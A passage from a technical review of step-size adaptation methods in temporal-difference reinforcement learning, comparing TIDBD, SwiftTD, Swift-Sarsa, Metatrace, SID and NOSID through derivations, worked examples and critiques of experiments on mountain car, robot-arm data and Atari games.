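$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_i x_i z_i)\,h_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,z_i$$

As in IDBD, the factor in brackets becomes 0 if it would be negative.

The first test of TIDBD used a 5-by-5 grid with a random policy and one feature per square. With the best initial step-size, 0.0025, TIDBD was only modestly better than TD. For every other initial step-size, at least one of 21 values of μ improved on TD. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because TIDBD was run with 21 settings at each initial step-size and TD with only one.

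To test whether the method could find useful features, they added ten random numbers to mountain car's position and velocity. The policy was fixed, and the learner only predicted its returns. They plotted the step-sizes of two features they describe as representative. The relevant feature's step-size rose, while the random feature's stayed near zero.

The main test used recordings of people controlling a robot arm during a dexterity exercise, and the learner predicted the future position of the gripper. TD's step-size, TIDBD's μ and RMSProp's decay rate were tuned at each value of λ, while Dabney and Barto's method started from α = 1. Across 24 recordings, TIDBD had the lowest error at every λ, and its advantage was largest at low λ.

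This was the version with replacing traces, which set a feature's trace to 1 when the feature is active instead of adding 1 to it. With these traces, every μ in the sweep roughly matched or beat the best fixed step-size. With ordinary accumulating traces, TIDBD got worse at high λ and could diverge when μ was also large. A feature that stays active builds up a large trace, and successive updates to its weight have the same sign, so TIDBD raises its step-size too.

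Every TIDBD run on the robot data started from a step-size of 0.5/9, which gave an effective step-size of 0.5 because nine features were active at a time. The experiment shows that μ was easier to choose than α given a sensible initial step-size, but it didn't test a poor one. Kearney and colleagues call the need to tune μ the method's greatest limitation and suggest adding Autostep's normalization.

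### A step-size judged by the wrong error

TIDBD updates its weights using the λ-return, but it adapts each step-size using only the one-step TD error at the moment the feature is active. Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton (2024) argue in *SwiftTD* that when λ is above 0, this mismatch can keep the step-sizes of useful features from rising.

In a small example, a bell rings for one step and a reward of 1 arrives five steps later. No other feature is active, γ = λ = 1, α = 0.1, and the bell's weight starts at 0. On the first trial, the reward causes an error of 1, which the trace passes back to the bell, so its weight and h both become 0.1. On the second trial, the learner predicts 0.1 when the bell rings and 0 on the next step, because no feature is active then. This drop produces an error of −0.1, and the reward later produces an error of 1.

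| Second trial | TD error | Change in β, TIDBD | Change in β, using a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | −0.1 | −0.01μ | −0.01μ |
| Reward | 1.0 | 0 | +0.10μ |
| Total | | −0.01μ | +0.09μ |

The prediction was 0.9 too low, so a larger step-size on the first trial would have helped. TIDBD lowers the step-size anyway, because the bell feature is off when the reward arrives. The last column instead uses a second eligibility trace, p, which remembers the product of the feature and its h until later errors arrive:

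$$p_i \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\,p_i + h_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \mu\,\delta\,p_i$$

The two rules are identical when λ = 0. They also differ less when features in the intervening states already predict the reward, because the one-step error at the bell then contains some of the missing information. Kearney and colleagues found that TIDBD had its biggest advantage at low λ, which is consistent with the objection but could have other causes.

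Markus Thill had proposed a different rule in 2015. *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)* (Javed, 2021) compares the two algorithms and shows that Thill multiplied the current error by the ordinary trace z_i and the current h_i. His rule therefore pairs earlier features with a value of h that includes later updates, whereas the trace p stores each feature with the h it had at the time. Javed and colleagues attribute Thill's rule to a mistake in the derivation.

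### SwiftTD's three parts

SwiftTD builds on an algorithm that van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe. Ordinary TD(λ) only approximates updating toward the λ-return at every step, and the approximation is poor when α is large. True Online TD(λ) makes the update exact at little extra cost. Its trace includes the step-size and has a correction for what the trace already covers:

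$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\,z_i + \alpha_i x_i\,(1 - \gamma\lambda\, z\cdot x)$$

The z·x on the right-hand side uses the old trace. The weight update also has a small term that corrects for the change in the current state's prediction since the previous step.

The correction matters when the car stays on the same tiles for many steps. With an effective step-size of 0.5 and γλ = 0.792, an ordinary accumulating trace grows until one TD error moves the current prediction by 2.4 times the error. With the True Online trace, the multiple levels off at 0.83, and it can never exceed 1 if the effective step-size is at most 1. Limiting the effective step-size therefore prevents overshooting in True Online TD(λ) but not in TD(λ).

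SwiftTD's first addition is to learn a separate step-size for each feature, using the trace p. The memory h_i has the same meaning as in IDBD, with extra terms for True Online TD's corrections. SwiftTD also divides each change in β_i by the current step-size:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \frac{\mu}{\alpha_i}\,\delta\,p_i$$

The division removes IDBD's difficulty in raising a step-size that has become very small. A step-size that has fallen to 10⁻⁷ can grow about as fast, in percentage terms, as one at 10⁻³. The recommended initial step-size is 10⁻⁷.

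The derivation ignores the effect of the weights on the target, as ordinary TD does. Javed and colleagues also derived a version that includes this effect and compared the two on Atari with ordinary TD(λ). Ignoring the effect worked better on average and more than halved the error in some games. Its worst result was on Atlantis, where the full version was 20% better. The update for h involves a similar choice, and including the effect there can make h grow exponentially.

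The second addition is a bound, η, on the rate of learning, E, which is the same sum of α_ix_i² that Autostep caps at 1. When E exceeds η, SwiftTD multiplies the step-sizes in that update by η/E. Suppose 20 features are active, each with a value of 1 and a step-size of 0.1, so that E is 2. With η = 0.5, SwiftTD reduces each step-size to 0.025 for that update, which lowers the rate to 0.5. If the prediction is 0 and the λ-return is 20, the unscaled update would move the prediction to 40, overshooting by 20, while the scaled update moves it to 10.

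This scaling applies to a single update and leaves the stored step-sizes at 0.1. SwiftTD's third addition lowers the stored values by multiplying each active binary feature's step-size by ε, typically 0.9, whenever E exceeds η. If the same 20 features stay active, it takes 14 such updates to bring E from 2 to below 0.5. SwiftTD also resets these features' meta-gradient memory to zero, which Javed and colleagues found important in practice. Autostep stores the scaled-down step-sizes immediately, so one unusual input can cut them permanently, whereas SwiftTD cuts them by only 10%.

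### Two hours of Atari

The Atari Prediction Benchmark tests prediction separately from control. A pretrained Rainbow agent plays about 50 games while the learner watches and predicts the discounted sum of future rewards, with each reward clipped to between −1 and 1. Each run lasts 216,000 steps, or two hours of play at 30 frames per second. The score is the average squared difference between the predictions and the actual returns over the whole run, so slow learning worsens a method's score even if its final predictions are good.

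Javed and colleagues used a linear predictor with no neural network. They shrank each frame to 84 by 84 gray pixels and sorted each pixel's brightness into one of 16 bins, with a separate binary feature for each pixel and bin. A feature stays on for eight steps after its last activation, which lets the predictor detect motion. Adding the previous action and the reward gives 112,916 inputs, each with its own weight and, in SwiftTD, its own step-size.

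Every pixel falls in some bin, so at least 7,056 features are always on. Any shared step-size above 1/7,056, about 0.00014, therefore overshoots. Most of those features belong to an unchanging background. If a ball and its recent path activate 30 features, a shared step-size gives them together about 0.4% of each correction. The task resembles Sutton's 20-input problem but has thousands of times as many inputs.

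SwiftTD had a lower error than True Online TD(λ) in every game, and ten times lower in some. In Atlantis and Pooyan, True Online TD(λ) failed with every setting, while SwiftTD learned to predict when rewards were coming. SwiftTD's predictions in Pong and Pooyan were nearly perfect by the end of the run. Javed and colleagues added up each pixel's share of the rate of learning over the run. The largest shares fell on the path of the ball in Pong, and on the enemies, the bullets and the passing saucer in Space Invaders.

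The hyperparameters were tuned separately for each game, so these results test robustness only in the lenient sense. Each setting was run once, because a linear learner that starts from zero has no randomness, and the reported score is the best of those runs. Javed and colleagues say that tuning on a subset of games and using the same setting on all games gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't report those numbers.

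The search also favoured SwiftTD somewhat. Javed and colleagues say they tried the same number of settings for both methods, but the values they list come to 120 for SwiftTD and 60 for True Online TD(λ). Seven of the 12 step-sizes tried for True Online TD(λ) were 0.0003 or higher. With at least 7,056 active features, these give an effective step-size above 2, so errors on a fixed target grow with each update. That left about five useful step-sizes. A finer search might have narrowed the gap, but True Online TD(λ) would still have used one step-size for all features.

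True Online TD(λ) was the only outside method in the comparison. The experiment doesn't show how much SwiftTD gains over TIDBD, Autostep or Adam.

As with IDBD, the best μ for SwiftTD depends on the size of the rewards. Dividing by α_i does not help, because α_i does not depend on that size. Clipping the rewards on Atari reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the returns still vary in size. Across the eight games whose learning curves Javed and colleagues plot, the squared error ranges from a few hundredths to several tens. The tuning allowed μ to differ between games by up to a factor of 100.

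### What each part contributes

Javed and colleagues removed the additions one at a time. Removing learned step-sizes raised the error in all but one game. Removing the bound raised it in most games, and in Frostbite and Hero the learner diverged with every setting. The bound is therefore needed even after tuning μ, because the meta-gradient occasionally makes step-sizes too large, and a game can suddenly activate features in a new combination.

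Decay made little difference, but where it had an effect it always helped. Javed and colleagues suggest that it had little effect because their small initial step-sizes rarely reached the bound. Their search included only two initial step-sizes, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. The paper has no sensitivity curves for SwiftTD, and these experiments can't show whether it would recover from an initial step-size a thousand times too large.

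### With a layer of learned features

A second experiment put a small convolutional layer between the pixels and the predictor. Its 25 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, produced 42,025 features. SwiftTD's meta-gradient derivation holds only for linear predictors, so SwiftTD trained only the last layer and ordinary TD(λ) trained the filters. The comparison method used True Online TD(λ) for the last layer. Each method had 5 runs per setting for tuning and 15 more for the final result.

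SwiftTD had a lower error in almost every game. This is some evidence that it can handle feature drift, because the meaning of each feature changes as the filters learn. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the filters changed, which Javed and colleagues do not report. If the best step-sizes for the filters were small, the layer would have acted much like a fixed set of random features.

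The filters also had one shared step-size, tuned separately for each game over four values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. SwiftTD replaced only the last layer's step-size, so the filters' step-size still had to be tuned. Javed and colleagues mention that SwiftTD worked in preliminary tests with deeper networks but give no results.

### Finding two useful inputs among 60,000

*Swift-Sarsa* extends the method to control by learning a separate SwiftTD predictor for each action. Only the chosen action's trace receives the new features, while the traces of the other actions decay.

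Javed and Sutton tested it on a problem they designed, the operant conditioning benchmark. Every 50 to 70 steps, one of two cue inputs turns on for a single step. If the agent responds with the right one of four actions, it receives a reward four to six steps later. The other inputs are noise, and each is on with the same probability, which starts at 5% and drifts between 1% and 10%. The best possible average reward is about 0.014 per step, or about one reward every 70 steps.

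With 60,000 inputs, about 3,000 noise inputs are on whenever a cue appears. If every input had the same step-size, the cue would receive about one three-thousandth of each correction. As the probability drifts, the number of active inputs ranges from about 600 to 6,000, so the effective step-size for a fixed α varies tenfold.

Over 300,000 steps, Swift-Sarsa came close to the best possible reward for a wide range of initial step-sizes and meta-step-sizes. Performance improved as μ increased, which is evidence that learning the step-sizes was useful. Performance was worse with 60,000 inputs than with 30,000. Unlike the SwiftTD results, these are plotted over a grid of settings, so they show sensitivity directly. But every point on the grid uses the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether one setting would work for other tasks.

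In a separate comparison, Swift-Sarsa did better with decay (ε = 0.999) than without it when the initial step-sizes were too large. The bound already makes such updates safe, but it scales every active step-size equally, so it doesn't favour the cue. Hitting the bound also resets h, so the meta-gradient adapts the step-sizes little while E stays too high. Decay lowers E until the meta-gradient can adapt them effectively.

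Suppose every step-size starts at 0.001 and η is 1. With 3,000 active inputs, E is 3. A noise input's step-size falls to a third after about 1,100 activations. Because the input is active on one step in 20, this takes roughly 22,000 steps on which the agent chooses the same action. Each cue is active fewer than 200 times in that period, so it keeps more than four-fifths of its step-size. Decay therefore favours the cues partly because they are rare. On a task where the useful inputs are active most of the time, it would shrink their step-sizes most.

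### From linear prediction to control with a network

The Atari experiments use a trained agent whose policy never changes. The target still moves as the learner's predictions improve, but not because of changes in the policy. Swift-Sarsa's agent does change its policy, but its actions affect only the rewards, not the next inputs. A random policy also finds the right action often enough to make exploration easy. In a full Atari game, a better policy also leads to new screens and activates features that used to be rare.

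The bound will probably carry over to networks better than the meta-gradient. With gradients in place of features, E is only a first-order approximation, but it takes little compute and works for every layer. Stream-Q already relies on a version of the bound, since Nilaksh and colleagues describe the effective step-size as Stream-Q's criterion for stability.

Like IDBD, SwiftTD's meta-gradient ignores the effect of one weight's step-size on the other weights. This is riskier in a network, because changing an early weight also changes the features that later weights multiply. Feature drift can also make a learned step-size wrong. No experiment with SwiftTD suddenly changes the task or the features and measures how long it takes to recover.

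Javed and Sutton think Swift-Sarsa with better features, such as tile coding, might match deep reinforcement learning on Atari, but they have not tested this. They also say the method needs testing on a wider range of control problems. Metatrace (2018) had already used a multi-step objective to adapt the step-size in agents that learn to act, including some with deep networks.

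## Metatrace on mountain car with fixed and drifting features

When an agent learns to act, the step-size affects its data as well as its predictions, because a faster learner changes its actions sooner and so reaches different states. Metatrace, which Young and colleagues published six years before SwiftTD, adapts the step-size of an actor-critic agent. The scalar version learns one step-size for all the weights, the vector version learns one for each weight, and the mixed version does both.

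### An objective for the step-size

The actor and critic share one list of weights, and each update follows the gradient of U = v̂(S) + ½ log π(A|S). Over time, these updates reduce the objective

$$J = \frac12\sum_t\Bigl[\bigl(G^\lambda_t-\hat v(S_t)\bigr)^2 - \log\pi(A_t|S_t)\,\bigl(G^\lambda_t-\hat v(S_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second falls when the agent raises the probability of an action that turned out better than predicted. Young and colleagues hold the λ-return fixed when differentiating, along with the prediction in the second term. Otherwise the agent could lower J by changing the critic to make the actor's choices look good.

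This objective assumes a single, fixed list of weights, so it can't be used to choose α, which matters only through how the weights change. Young and colleagues therefore evaluate each term with the weights the agent had at that moment, w_t. They write α = exp(β), as in IDBD, and differentiate with respect to β. With h for the derivative of the weights with respect to β, the result is

$$-\frac{\partial J}{\partial\beta} = \sum_t \bigl(\nabla U_t\cdot h_t\bigr)\bigl(G^\lambda_t-\hat v(S_t)\bigr)$$

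The last factor is a weighted sum of TD errors that mostly lie in the future. Collecting the terms that belong to each TD error instead gives a sum the agent can compute as it goes, because every δ then multiplies a fading sum of earlier values of ∇U·h. The algorithm stores that sum as a second eligibility trace, z_β, which in the scalar version is a single number:

$$z_\beta \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, z_\beta + \nabla U\cdot h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \mu\,\delta\, z_\beta$$

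$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha z\,\bigl[\delta + (\gamma\nabla\hat v(S') - \nabla\hat v(S))\cdot h\bigr]$$

A larger α would have made the latest weight change larger, which contributes αzδ to the update for h. It would also have given the agent slightly different weights and therefore a slightly different TD error, which the second term in the brackets accounts for.

On mountain car, all the weights start at zero and every step gives a reward of −1, so the first TD error is −1. Since h is still zero, β does not change, and h becomes −αz. If the car is still on the same tiles at the next step and takes the same action, ∇U·h is negative. The second error is also about −1, so its product with ∇U·h is positive and α rises. The correct values are far below zero, so the errors tend to stay negative for a while and Metatrace keeps raising a step-size that started too low. If the updates begin to overshoot,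 the errors change sign and α falls.

### What the derivation leaves out

Young and colleagues treat the eligibility trace z as if it did not depend on the weights, which drops all second derivatives. This is exact for a critic with tile coding, because the gradient of the prediction is the feature vector. The actor's log π is not linear in its weights, so for the actor it is an approximation, even on mountain car.

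Metatrace also ignores the effect of the step-size on which actions the agent takes. A different α would have produced a different policy and different experience, but Metatrace adjusts α using only the errors on the states the agent visited. If a larger step-size would have got the car out of the valley ten episodes earlier, the update does not account for that. Young and colleagues leave open how to include this effect online and how much it would matter.

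The derivation also holds the bootstrapped target fixed in the objective, as ordinary TD learning does, but includes the effect of the weights on the next prediction in the update for h. Young and colleagues reason that h should track the actual effect of a change in α on the weights, so it should include every effect that takes little computation. Javed and colleagues later pointed out, in deriving SwiftTD, that this choice can make h grow exponentially.

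### Normalization and the cap

Without normalization, the best μ would depend on the size of the rewards, as it does in IDBD. Young and colleagues therefore follow Autostep and divide each change in β by a running maximum of the size of these changes. This limits the change in β to at most μ per step, before the cap described below is applied.

This gives μ a meaning that does not depend on the rewards. At μ = 2⁻⁶, α can change by at most about 1.6% per step, so lowering it 32-fold takes at least 222 steps, a little over one full-length episode of mountain car. At μ = 2⁻¹¹, the minimum is about 7,100 steps, or 35 episodes.

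Autostep has a separate parameter for how fast the running maximum fades. Metatrace uses μ to control both this and how fast the step-size changes, which removes a parameter but means the two rates can't be set separately. With a small μ, the step-size changes slowly and an old spike also affects the running maximum for longer, about 2,000 steps at μ = 2⁻¹¹.

Metatrace also caps the effective step-size, α‖∇U‖². It keeps a running maximum, u, which decays at the rate 1 − γλ, so u roughly covers the states that still contribute to the trace. Whenever u exceeds 1, the algorithm divides α by u and stores the lower value. But in the algorithm as Young and colleagues write it, the division does not reduce u, so one excess triggers several divisions. Suppose the effective step-size reaches 2, ‖∇U‖² stays constant and γλ = 0.792. The first division brings the effective step-size to 1, which would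 be enough to prevent overshooting. But u is still 1.79 on the next step, so the algorithm divides again. After five divisions, the effective step-size is 0.26. If this is too low, the meta-gradient has to raise α again.

### One step-size, many, or both

The vector version gives each weight its own β, h, trace and running maximum. Like IDBD, it ignores the effect of one weight's step-size on the other weights. The effective step-size becomes the sum over all weights of α_i times the squared gradient for weight i, and the cap divides every α_i by the same number.

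The mixed version sets each step-size to exp(β̂ + β_i). The shared part β̂ starts at the logarithm of the initial step-size and learns from every experience, as in the scalar version. The individual corrections β_i start at zero and learn as in the vector version, and the cap lowers only β̂. In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Young and colleagues explain that β̂ can use all the data to find a good base step-size, while the corrections adjust it where that helps.

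All three versions need computation proportional to the number of weights, like the actor-critic agent itself, but they differ in memory. Besides the weights and the ordinary trace, the scalar version stores one extra list with one entry per weight, the vector version stores four, and the mixed version stores five.

### Plain mountain car

The first test used the mountain car described earlier, with the same 1,600 tile features, γ and λ. Young and colleagues ran the agent without tuning the step-size, trying powers of two from far too low to so high that the agent learned nothing. They then repeated the runs with scalar Metatrace, using the same values as initial step-sizes and six values of μ. Each curve averages 10 runs.

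Without tuning, the result depended heavily on α, and there was no improvement at the highest value, 2⁻⁵. The critic's effective step-size at that value is only 0.5, which would be safe without a trace. The failure probably occurred because the trace builds up when the car stays on the same tiles.

Other untuned control agents also have a sharp upper limit on the step-size. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) tested both algorithms on two small standard problems, Cliff Walking and Taxi. Performance held until the step-size reached about 1.0 on Cliff Walking and 0.8 on Taxi, then dropped steeply. Agents with small step-sizes were stable but earned much less reward in the same number of updates. The paper's remedy is an implicit update like the one Tamar and colleagues used in Sarsa(λ).

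Scalar Metatrace brought the learning curves for different initial step-sizes much closer together over a fairly broad range of μ. It helped most when the initial step-size was far from the best one.

At a step-size of 2⁻⁵, normalization made learning generally more stable, but any initial reduction in the step-size must have come from the meta-gradient rather than the cap. If the policy is a softmax over the three actions with separate weights for each, as is usual, α‖∇U‖² lies between 0.5 and 0.75 at 2⁻⁵, so the cap does nothing until α has risen by at least a third.

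The cap also can't detect the problem with the trace, because it measures the gradient at each state separately. This limitation may affect the comparison with two older methods.

### SID and NOSID

Metatrace had two close predecessors, SID and its normalized version NOSID, which Dabney (2014) derived for the control algorithm Sarsa(λ) in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*. Both learn a single shared step-size by following the meta-gradient of the λ-return error.

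SID starts from an objective with one fixed list of weights, and its update for β multiplies the current error by z·h. This update has the scalar form of the mismatch in Thill's rule, because it pairs old gradients with a value of h that includes later updates. In the example of the bell and delayed reward, h for the bell is 0.1 when it rings on the second trial and 0.08 after the small error that follows. When the reward arrives, Metatrace uses 0.1 and SID uses 0.08. Over the whole trial, β rises by 0.09μ with Metatrace and 0.07μ with SID. Both rules correctly raise α, whereas TIDBD lowers it.

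Young and colleagues adapted SID and NOSID to the actor-critic agent and ran them on the same mountain-car test.

| Method | Values of μ plotted | Results from different initial step-sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar Metatrace, not normalized | 2⁻¹⁹ to 2⁻¹⁴ | Much more similar than without tuning |
| SID | 2⁻¹⁹ to 2⁻¹⁴ | Very similar to Metatrace without normalization |
| Scalar Metatrace, normalized | 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁶ | Much more similar than without tuning, and more stable from 2⁻⁵ |
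| NOSID | 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻¹⁰ | Less affected by initial step-sizes that are too high |

SID and unnormalized Metatrace behaved almost identically, so the choice of h in the update made little difference on this problem. Young and colleagues expect a larger difference when the agent updates each weight more often, because h then changes more between a visit and the errors that follow it.

Mountain car may also be too easy to reveal such differences. Dabney compares two algorithms that both came close to the best possible score on the standard version, with no statistically significant difference between them. On a harder version, with a lower top speed towards the goal and noise in the movements and rewards, the algorithm that had looked worse was clearly better.

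NOSID handled high initial step-sizes better than normalized Metatrace and kept its performance over a wider range of μ. Young and colleagues attribute this to NOSID's normalization, but its cap may also contribute. In its original form, NOSID limits αz·(x − γx′), the quantity in Dabney and Barto's rule, which includes the build-up of the trace. Suppose α is 2⁻⁵, the car has been on the same 16 tiles for some time, and eight of them change at once. NOSID's quantity is then about 1.2, so NOSID lowers α by 18%. Metatrace's quantity is at most 0.75, so α stays the same.

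Metatrace stays stable here up to a μ of about 2⁻⁶, whereas NOSID becomes unstable around 2⁻⁸. Normalization has also moved Metatrace's useful values of μ further up than NOSID's, which Young and colleagues take as a sign that the best μ would vary less from problem to problem. They also point out that NOSID normalizes by the largest value seen so far, which never decays. If the features change in size, an old maximum would keep shrinking the updates to β.

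### Fifteen tasks instead of one

Dabney's own experiments are broader than the mountain-car test and less favourable to learning a shared step-size. They covered 15 control problems, six with discrete states and nine with continuous states. For each method and problem, Dabney ran five independent random searches of 100 settings each and then ran the best settings 30 times. Plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried shows how much tuning each method needs.

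NOSID did not improve performance on average, although it was among the best methods on a few problems. On a simulated HIV treatment task with very large rewards, SID diverged and NOSID did not. On these tasks, both were harder to tune than ordinary Sarsa(λ) with a fixed step-size.

Autostep, which learns a step-size for each weight, was fairly consistently among the best methods. But the settings that had worked for all of Mahmood's prediction problems did not carry over to control, and Dabney had to tune μ and the fading rate separately for each problem. A μ that is robust for prediction may therefore not be robust for control.

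Two methods that don't need a tuned step-size or meta-step-size matched tuned Sarsa(λ). PARL2 works like Dabney and Barto's limit and can only lower α. VES sets α in proportion to the ratio of the squared length of the average update to the average squared length of the updates. This ratio is near 1 when successive updates point the same way and near 0 when they cancel. Both still require tuning λ and the exploration rate. They did slightly worse than expected on the problems with discrete states, where a separate table entry for each state allows very large step-sizes.

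Dabney's problems had fixed features, so they gave learned step-sizes little opportunity to help.

### When the features drift

For their second test, Young and colleagues changed mountain car in two ways to imitate what happens inside a network that is still learning. They made the active value of each of the 1,600 tile features flip at random between 1 and −1. They also added 32 noise features, each equally likely to be 1 or 0 at every step, so that on average 16 are on at any time, the same as the number of active tiles.

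The experiments used four drift rates, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ sign flips per feature per step, or one to three flips across the grid during a full-length episode. At a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, about 11% of the features have the opposite sign after 20,000 steps.

A flip makes the predictions less accurate. If a state's value is −64 and its 16 tiles share it equally, each weight is −4. When one tile flips, its contribution changes from −4 to 4 and the prediction rises to −56. To correct this, the agent has to move that one weight from −4 to 4, but it cannot tell from the error alone which tile has flipped. A step-size that decays towards zero would eventually be too small to make such corrections.

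Noise features lower the best step-size. They receive about half of every correction, although their correct weights are zero. Each noise feature is active in half of all steps, compared with one step in a hundred for an average tile, so its weight also changes far more often. With one shared step-size, the agent has to either accept this noise or correct the weights of the flipped tiles slowly.

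Every run started from α = 2⁻¹⁰. For each version of Metatrace, Young and colleagues plotted results for the tested value of μ with the highest average return over the last 100 episodes, averaging 20 runs per curve. All the methods learned quickly at first, before many features had flipped. Afterwards, all three versions of Metatrace beat the untuned agent to some degree.

Scalar Metatrace sped up early learning, but at the higher drift rates its performance eventually declined. A single step-size can't be low enough to suppress the noise features and still be high for the tiles. SID and NOSID have the same limitation, and *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) notes that neither can learn which features matter.

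Vector Metatrace usually performed worse than scalar Metatrace at first and better later. The noise features are active so often that their step-sizes get plenty of data and can fall towards zero. A tile's step-size adapts only while the car is in that tile and shortly afterwards.

Mixed Metatrace generally did best in the long run. Its shared part can raise the step-sizes of all the tiles together, including those the car seldom visits, while the individual corrections lower the step-sizes of the noise features.

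### Why the vector version fails on plain mountain car

On the original task, vector Metatrace was much less effective than the scalar version. Young and colleagues explain that few tiles are active at any time, so each α_i gets very few training examples. In a 200-step episode, an average tile is active twice. Its trace is multiplied by 0.792 at each step, so if errors are of similar size, each activation can change that tile's β by at most about 4.8μ. The total is at most roughly 10μ per episode, compared with up to 200μ for the scalar version's shared β.

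There is also less to gain from adapting step-sizes, because every tile is informative and none drifts, so there are no useless features whose step-sizes should go to zero. The test problem in *Swift-Sarsa* had thousands of noise inputs to suppress, and each was on for thousands of steps, so its step-size had far more data than a tile's step-size gets on mountain car.

### What the drifting test can and can't establish

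The gain over the untuned agent is hard to interpret. That agent used one fixed step-size, 2⁻¹⁰, while each version of Metatrace had its best μ selected. With about 32 active features, 2⁻¹⁰ gives the critic an effective step-size of 0.03. Part of the gain may come from an initial value that was too low, and a tuned fixed step-size could have narrowed the gap. The comparison between the three versions is fairer, because they all started from the same value and had the same choice of μ values.

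The drift is also milder than in a network. A flip changes a feature's sign but not its squared size, so the effective step-size stays the same. Features in a network can also grow, which raises the effective step-size. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the cap works with drifting features. All the tiles drift at the same rate, so separate step-sizes help mainly by suppressing 32 noise features.

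The step-sizes provide more direct evidence that the method works as intended. Under mixed Metatrace, Young and colleagues found lower step-sizes for the noise features than for the tiles in both the critic and the actor, with a much wider gap in the critic. They suggest this is because a prediction error in one state of mountain car does a lot of harm, spoiling the predictions for other states and misleading the actor, while a single poor action changes the car's path very little, so the objective contains only a weak signal about the actor's weights. They expect this to differ between problems.

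### Does μ replace α as the number to tune?

On plain mountain car, Metatrace made the agent less sensitive to the initial step-size. An untuned agent needs an α in the right region, while an agent with scalar Metatrace learned at similar speeds from most of the initial step-sizes, for values of μ spanning a factor of 32. On the drifting version, performance also followed a similar pattern over a broad range of μ.

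Even with normalization, the algorithm becomes unstable when μ exceeds about 2⁻⁶, just as it does when α is too large. Too small a μ is safer but can leave a poor initial step-size in place for many episodes. Normalization makes the limit easier to stay below, because μ is now the largest relative change the meta-gradient can make to α in one step, whatever the size of the rewards.

Both tests used the same car, tiles and reward of −1 per step, so they show that one μ can work for many initial step-sizes, but not that it can work for many tasks. For a harder test, Young and colleagues chose μ = 0.001, close to 2⁻¹⁰, from the mountain-car results and kept it fixed for deep networks learning Atari games.

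## Metatrace on five Atari games, and later online tuners for deep networks

The mountain car experiments used hand-designed features. In a harder test, Young and colleagues applied Metatrace to a convolutional network that learned its features from Atari game screens.

A single actor-critic agent played each game and updated its weights after every observed frame, using eligibility traces. It had no replay buffer and no parallel copies of the game. The network's input was the last four observed frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. The value prediction and the policy shared two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 256 units, and the network had roughly 680,000 weights in total. The emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so the agent could not do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Each run lasted 50 million game frames, of which the agent saw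 every fourth, or 12.5 million.

Young and colleagues kept γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8 and added a small bonus for varied actions. They found that Metatrace worked better on Atari when its step-size objective also included this bonus. They fixed μ at 0.001, so the meta-gradient can change α by at most 0.1% per frame. A tenfold change therefore takes at least 2,300 frames, a tiny part of a run, so any failure to correct a bad initial step-size must come from a poor signal, not a lack of time.

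### One sweep, then five games

The experiment began with a sweep of initial step-sizes on Seaquest, with one run per value for the untuned agent and for each version of Metatrace. At the highest step-size the untuned agent learned almost nothing, while every version of Metatrace made some progress. Scalar Metatrace got more of the runs with poor initial step-sizes past an early plateau, but did not seem to improve on the best ones. Vector and mixed Metatrace improved runs whose initial step-sizes were already near the best, but did not seem to help those with poor ones. This is puzzling for the mixed version, which includes the same kind of shared step-size as the scalar version. Young and colleagues warn that it is hard to draw conclusions from single runs.

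They then ran mixed Metatrace and the untuned agent on all five games, five times with each of the three best initial step-sizes from the sweep.

| Game | Mixed Metatrace compared with the untuned agent |
|---|---|
| Space Invaders | All three initial step-sizes beat the best untuned one |
| Seaquest | Two of the three beat the best untuned one |
| Asterix | All three learned faster early on and ended close to the best untuned one |
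| Beam Rider | Learned more slowly, especially compared with the best untuned step-size |
| Freeway | No progress with or without Metatrace |

In Freeway, the agent has to cross a busy road, and one that acts almost at random seldom reaches the other side. If that is why neither agent learned, no step-size could have helped, because there were hardly any rewards to learn from.

Young and colleagues suggest that there was too little signal in Beam Rider to tune the step-sizes. Learning in that game starts slowly and depends strongly on α. Early in training, the step-sizes may have drifted with the noise, without the meta-gradient ever reflecting the long-term harm this caused.

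Normalization may have made this worse, because it makes the changes in β, the logarithm of α, about equally large whether the meta-gradient contains a strong signal or only noise. With μ = 0.001, the running maximum that Metatrace divides by covers roughly the last thousand frames, and for Gaussian noise it would be about three standard deviations. A typical change in β would then be about a third of μ. If successive changes were independent, β would drift by about 0.3 in a million frames and by about 1 over the whole run, enough to raise or lower α by a factor of roughly 3. Correlated noise would move it further. The cap on the effective step-size stops α from drifting too high, but nothing comparable stops it from drifting too low.

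### Which claims survive

Five runs per setting are few for Atari, where scores can vary widely between runs. The choice of step-sizes is a bigger problem, because Seaquest was both the tuning game and a test game, and the best fixed step-size for the other games may lie outside the three selected by the sweep. Donâncio, Barrier and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Learning Rate for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN with several fixed step-sizes on six Atari games and found that the best value differed between games. In Metatrace's results, "the best untuned step-size" means the best of three, and a wider search might have found a fixed value that matched Metatrace even in Space Invaders.

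The experiment also doesn't compare Metatrace with Adam or RMSProp, which most people would use instead, and Young and colleagues didn't run the cap without the meta-gradient. The cap seemed to account for much of Autostep's success on Mahmood's robot data, and it could have done the same here.

The evidence that Metatrace reduces step-size sensitivity is much stronger than the evidence that it beats a well-chosen fixed step-size. Within the tested range, the agent's performance depended less on its initial step-size, even with a μ carried over from mountain car, a different task with a different kind of learner. That is a fairly strict test, but Young and colleagues tried no other μ on the five games, so the results do not show how wide the range of workable values is. The experiment also does not show whether Metatrace beats Adam.

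### MetaOptimize

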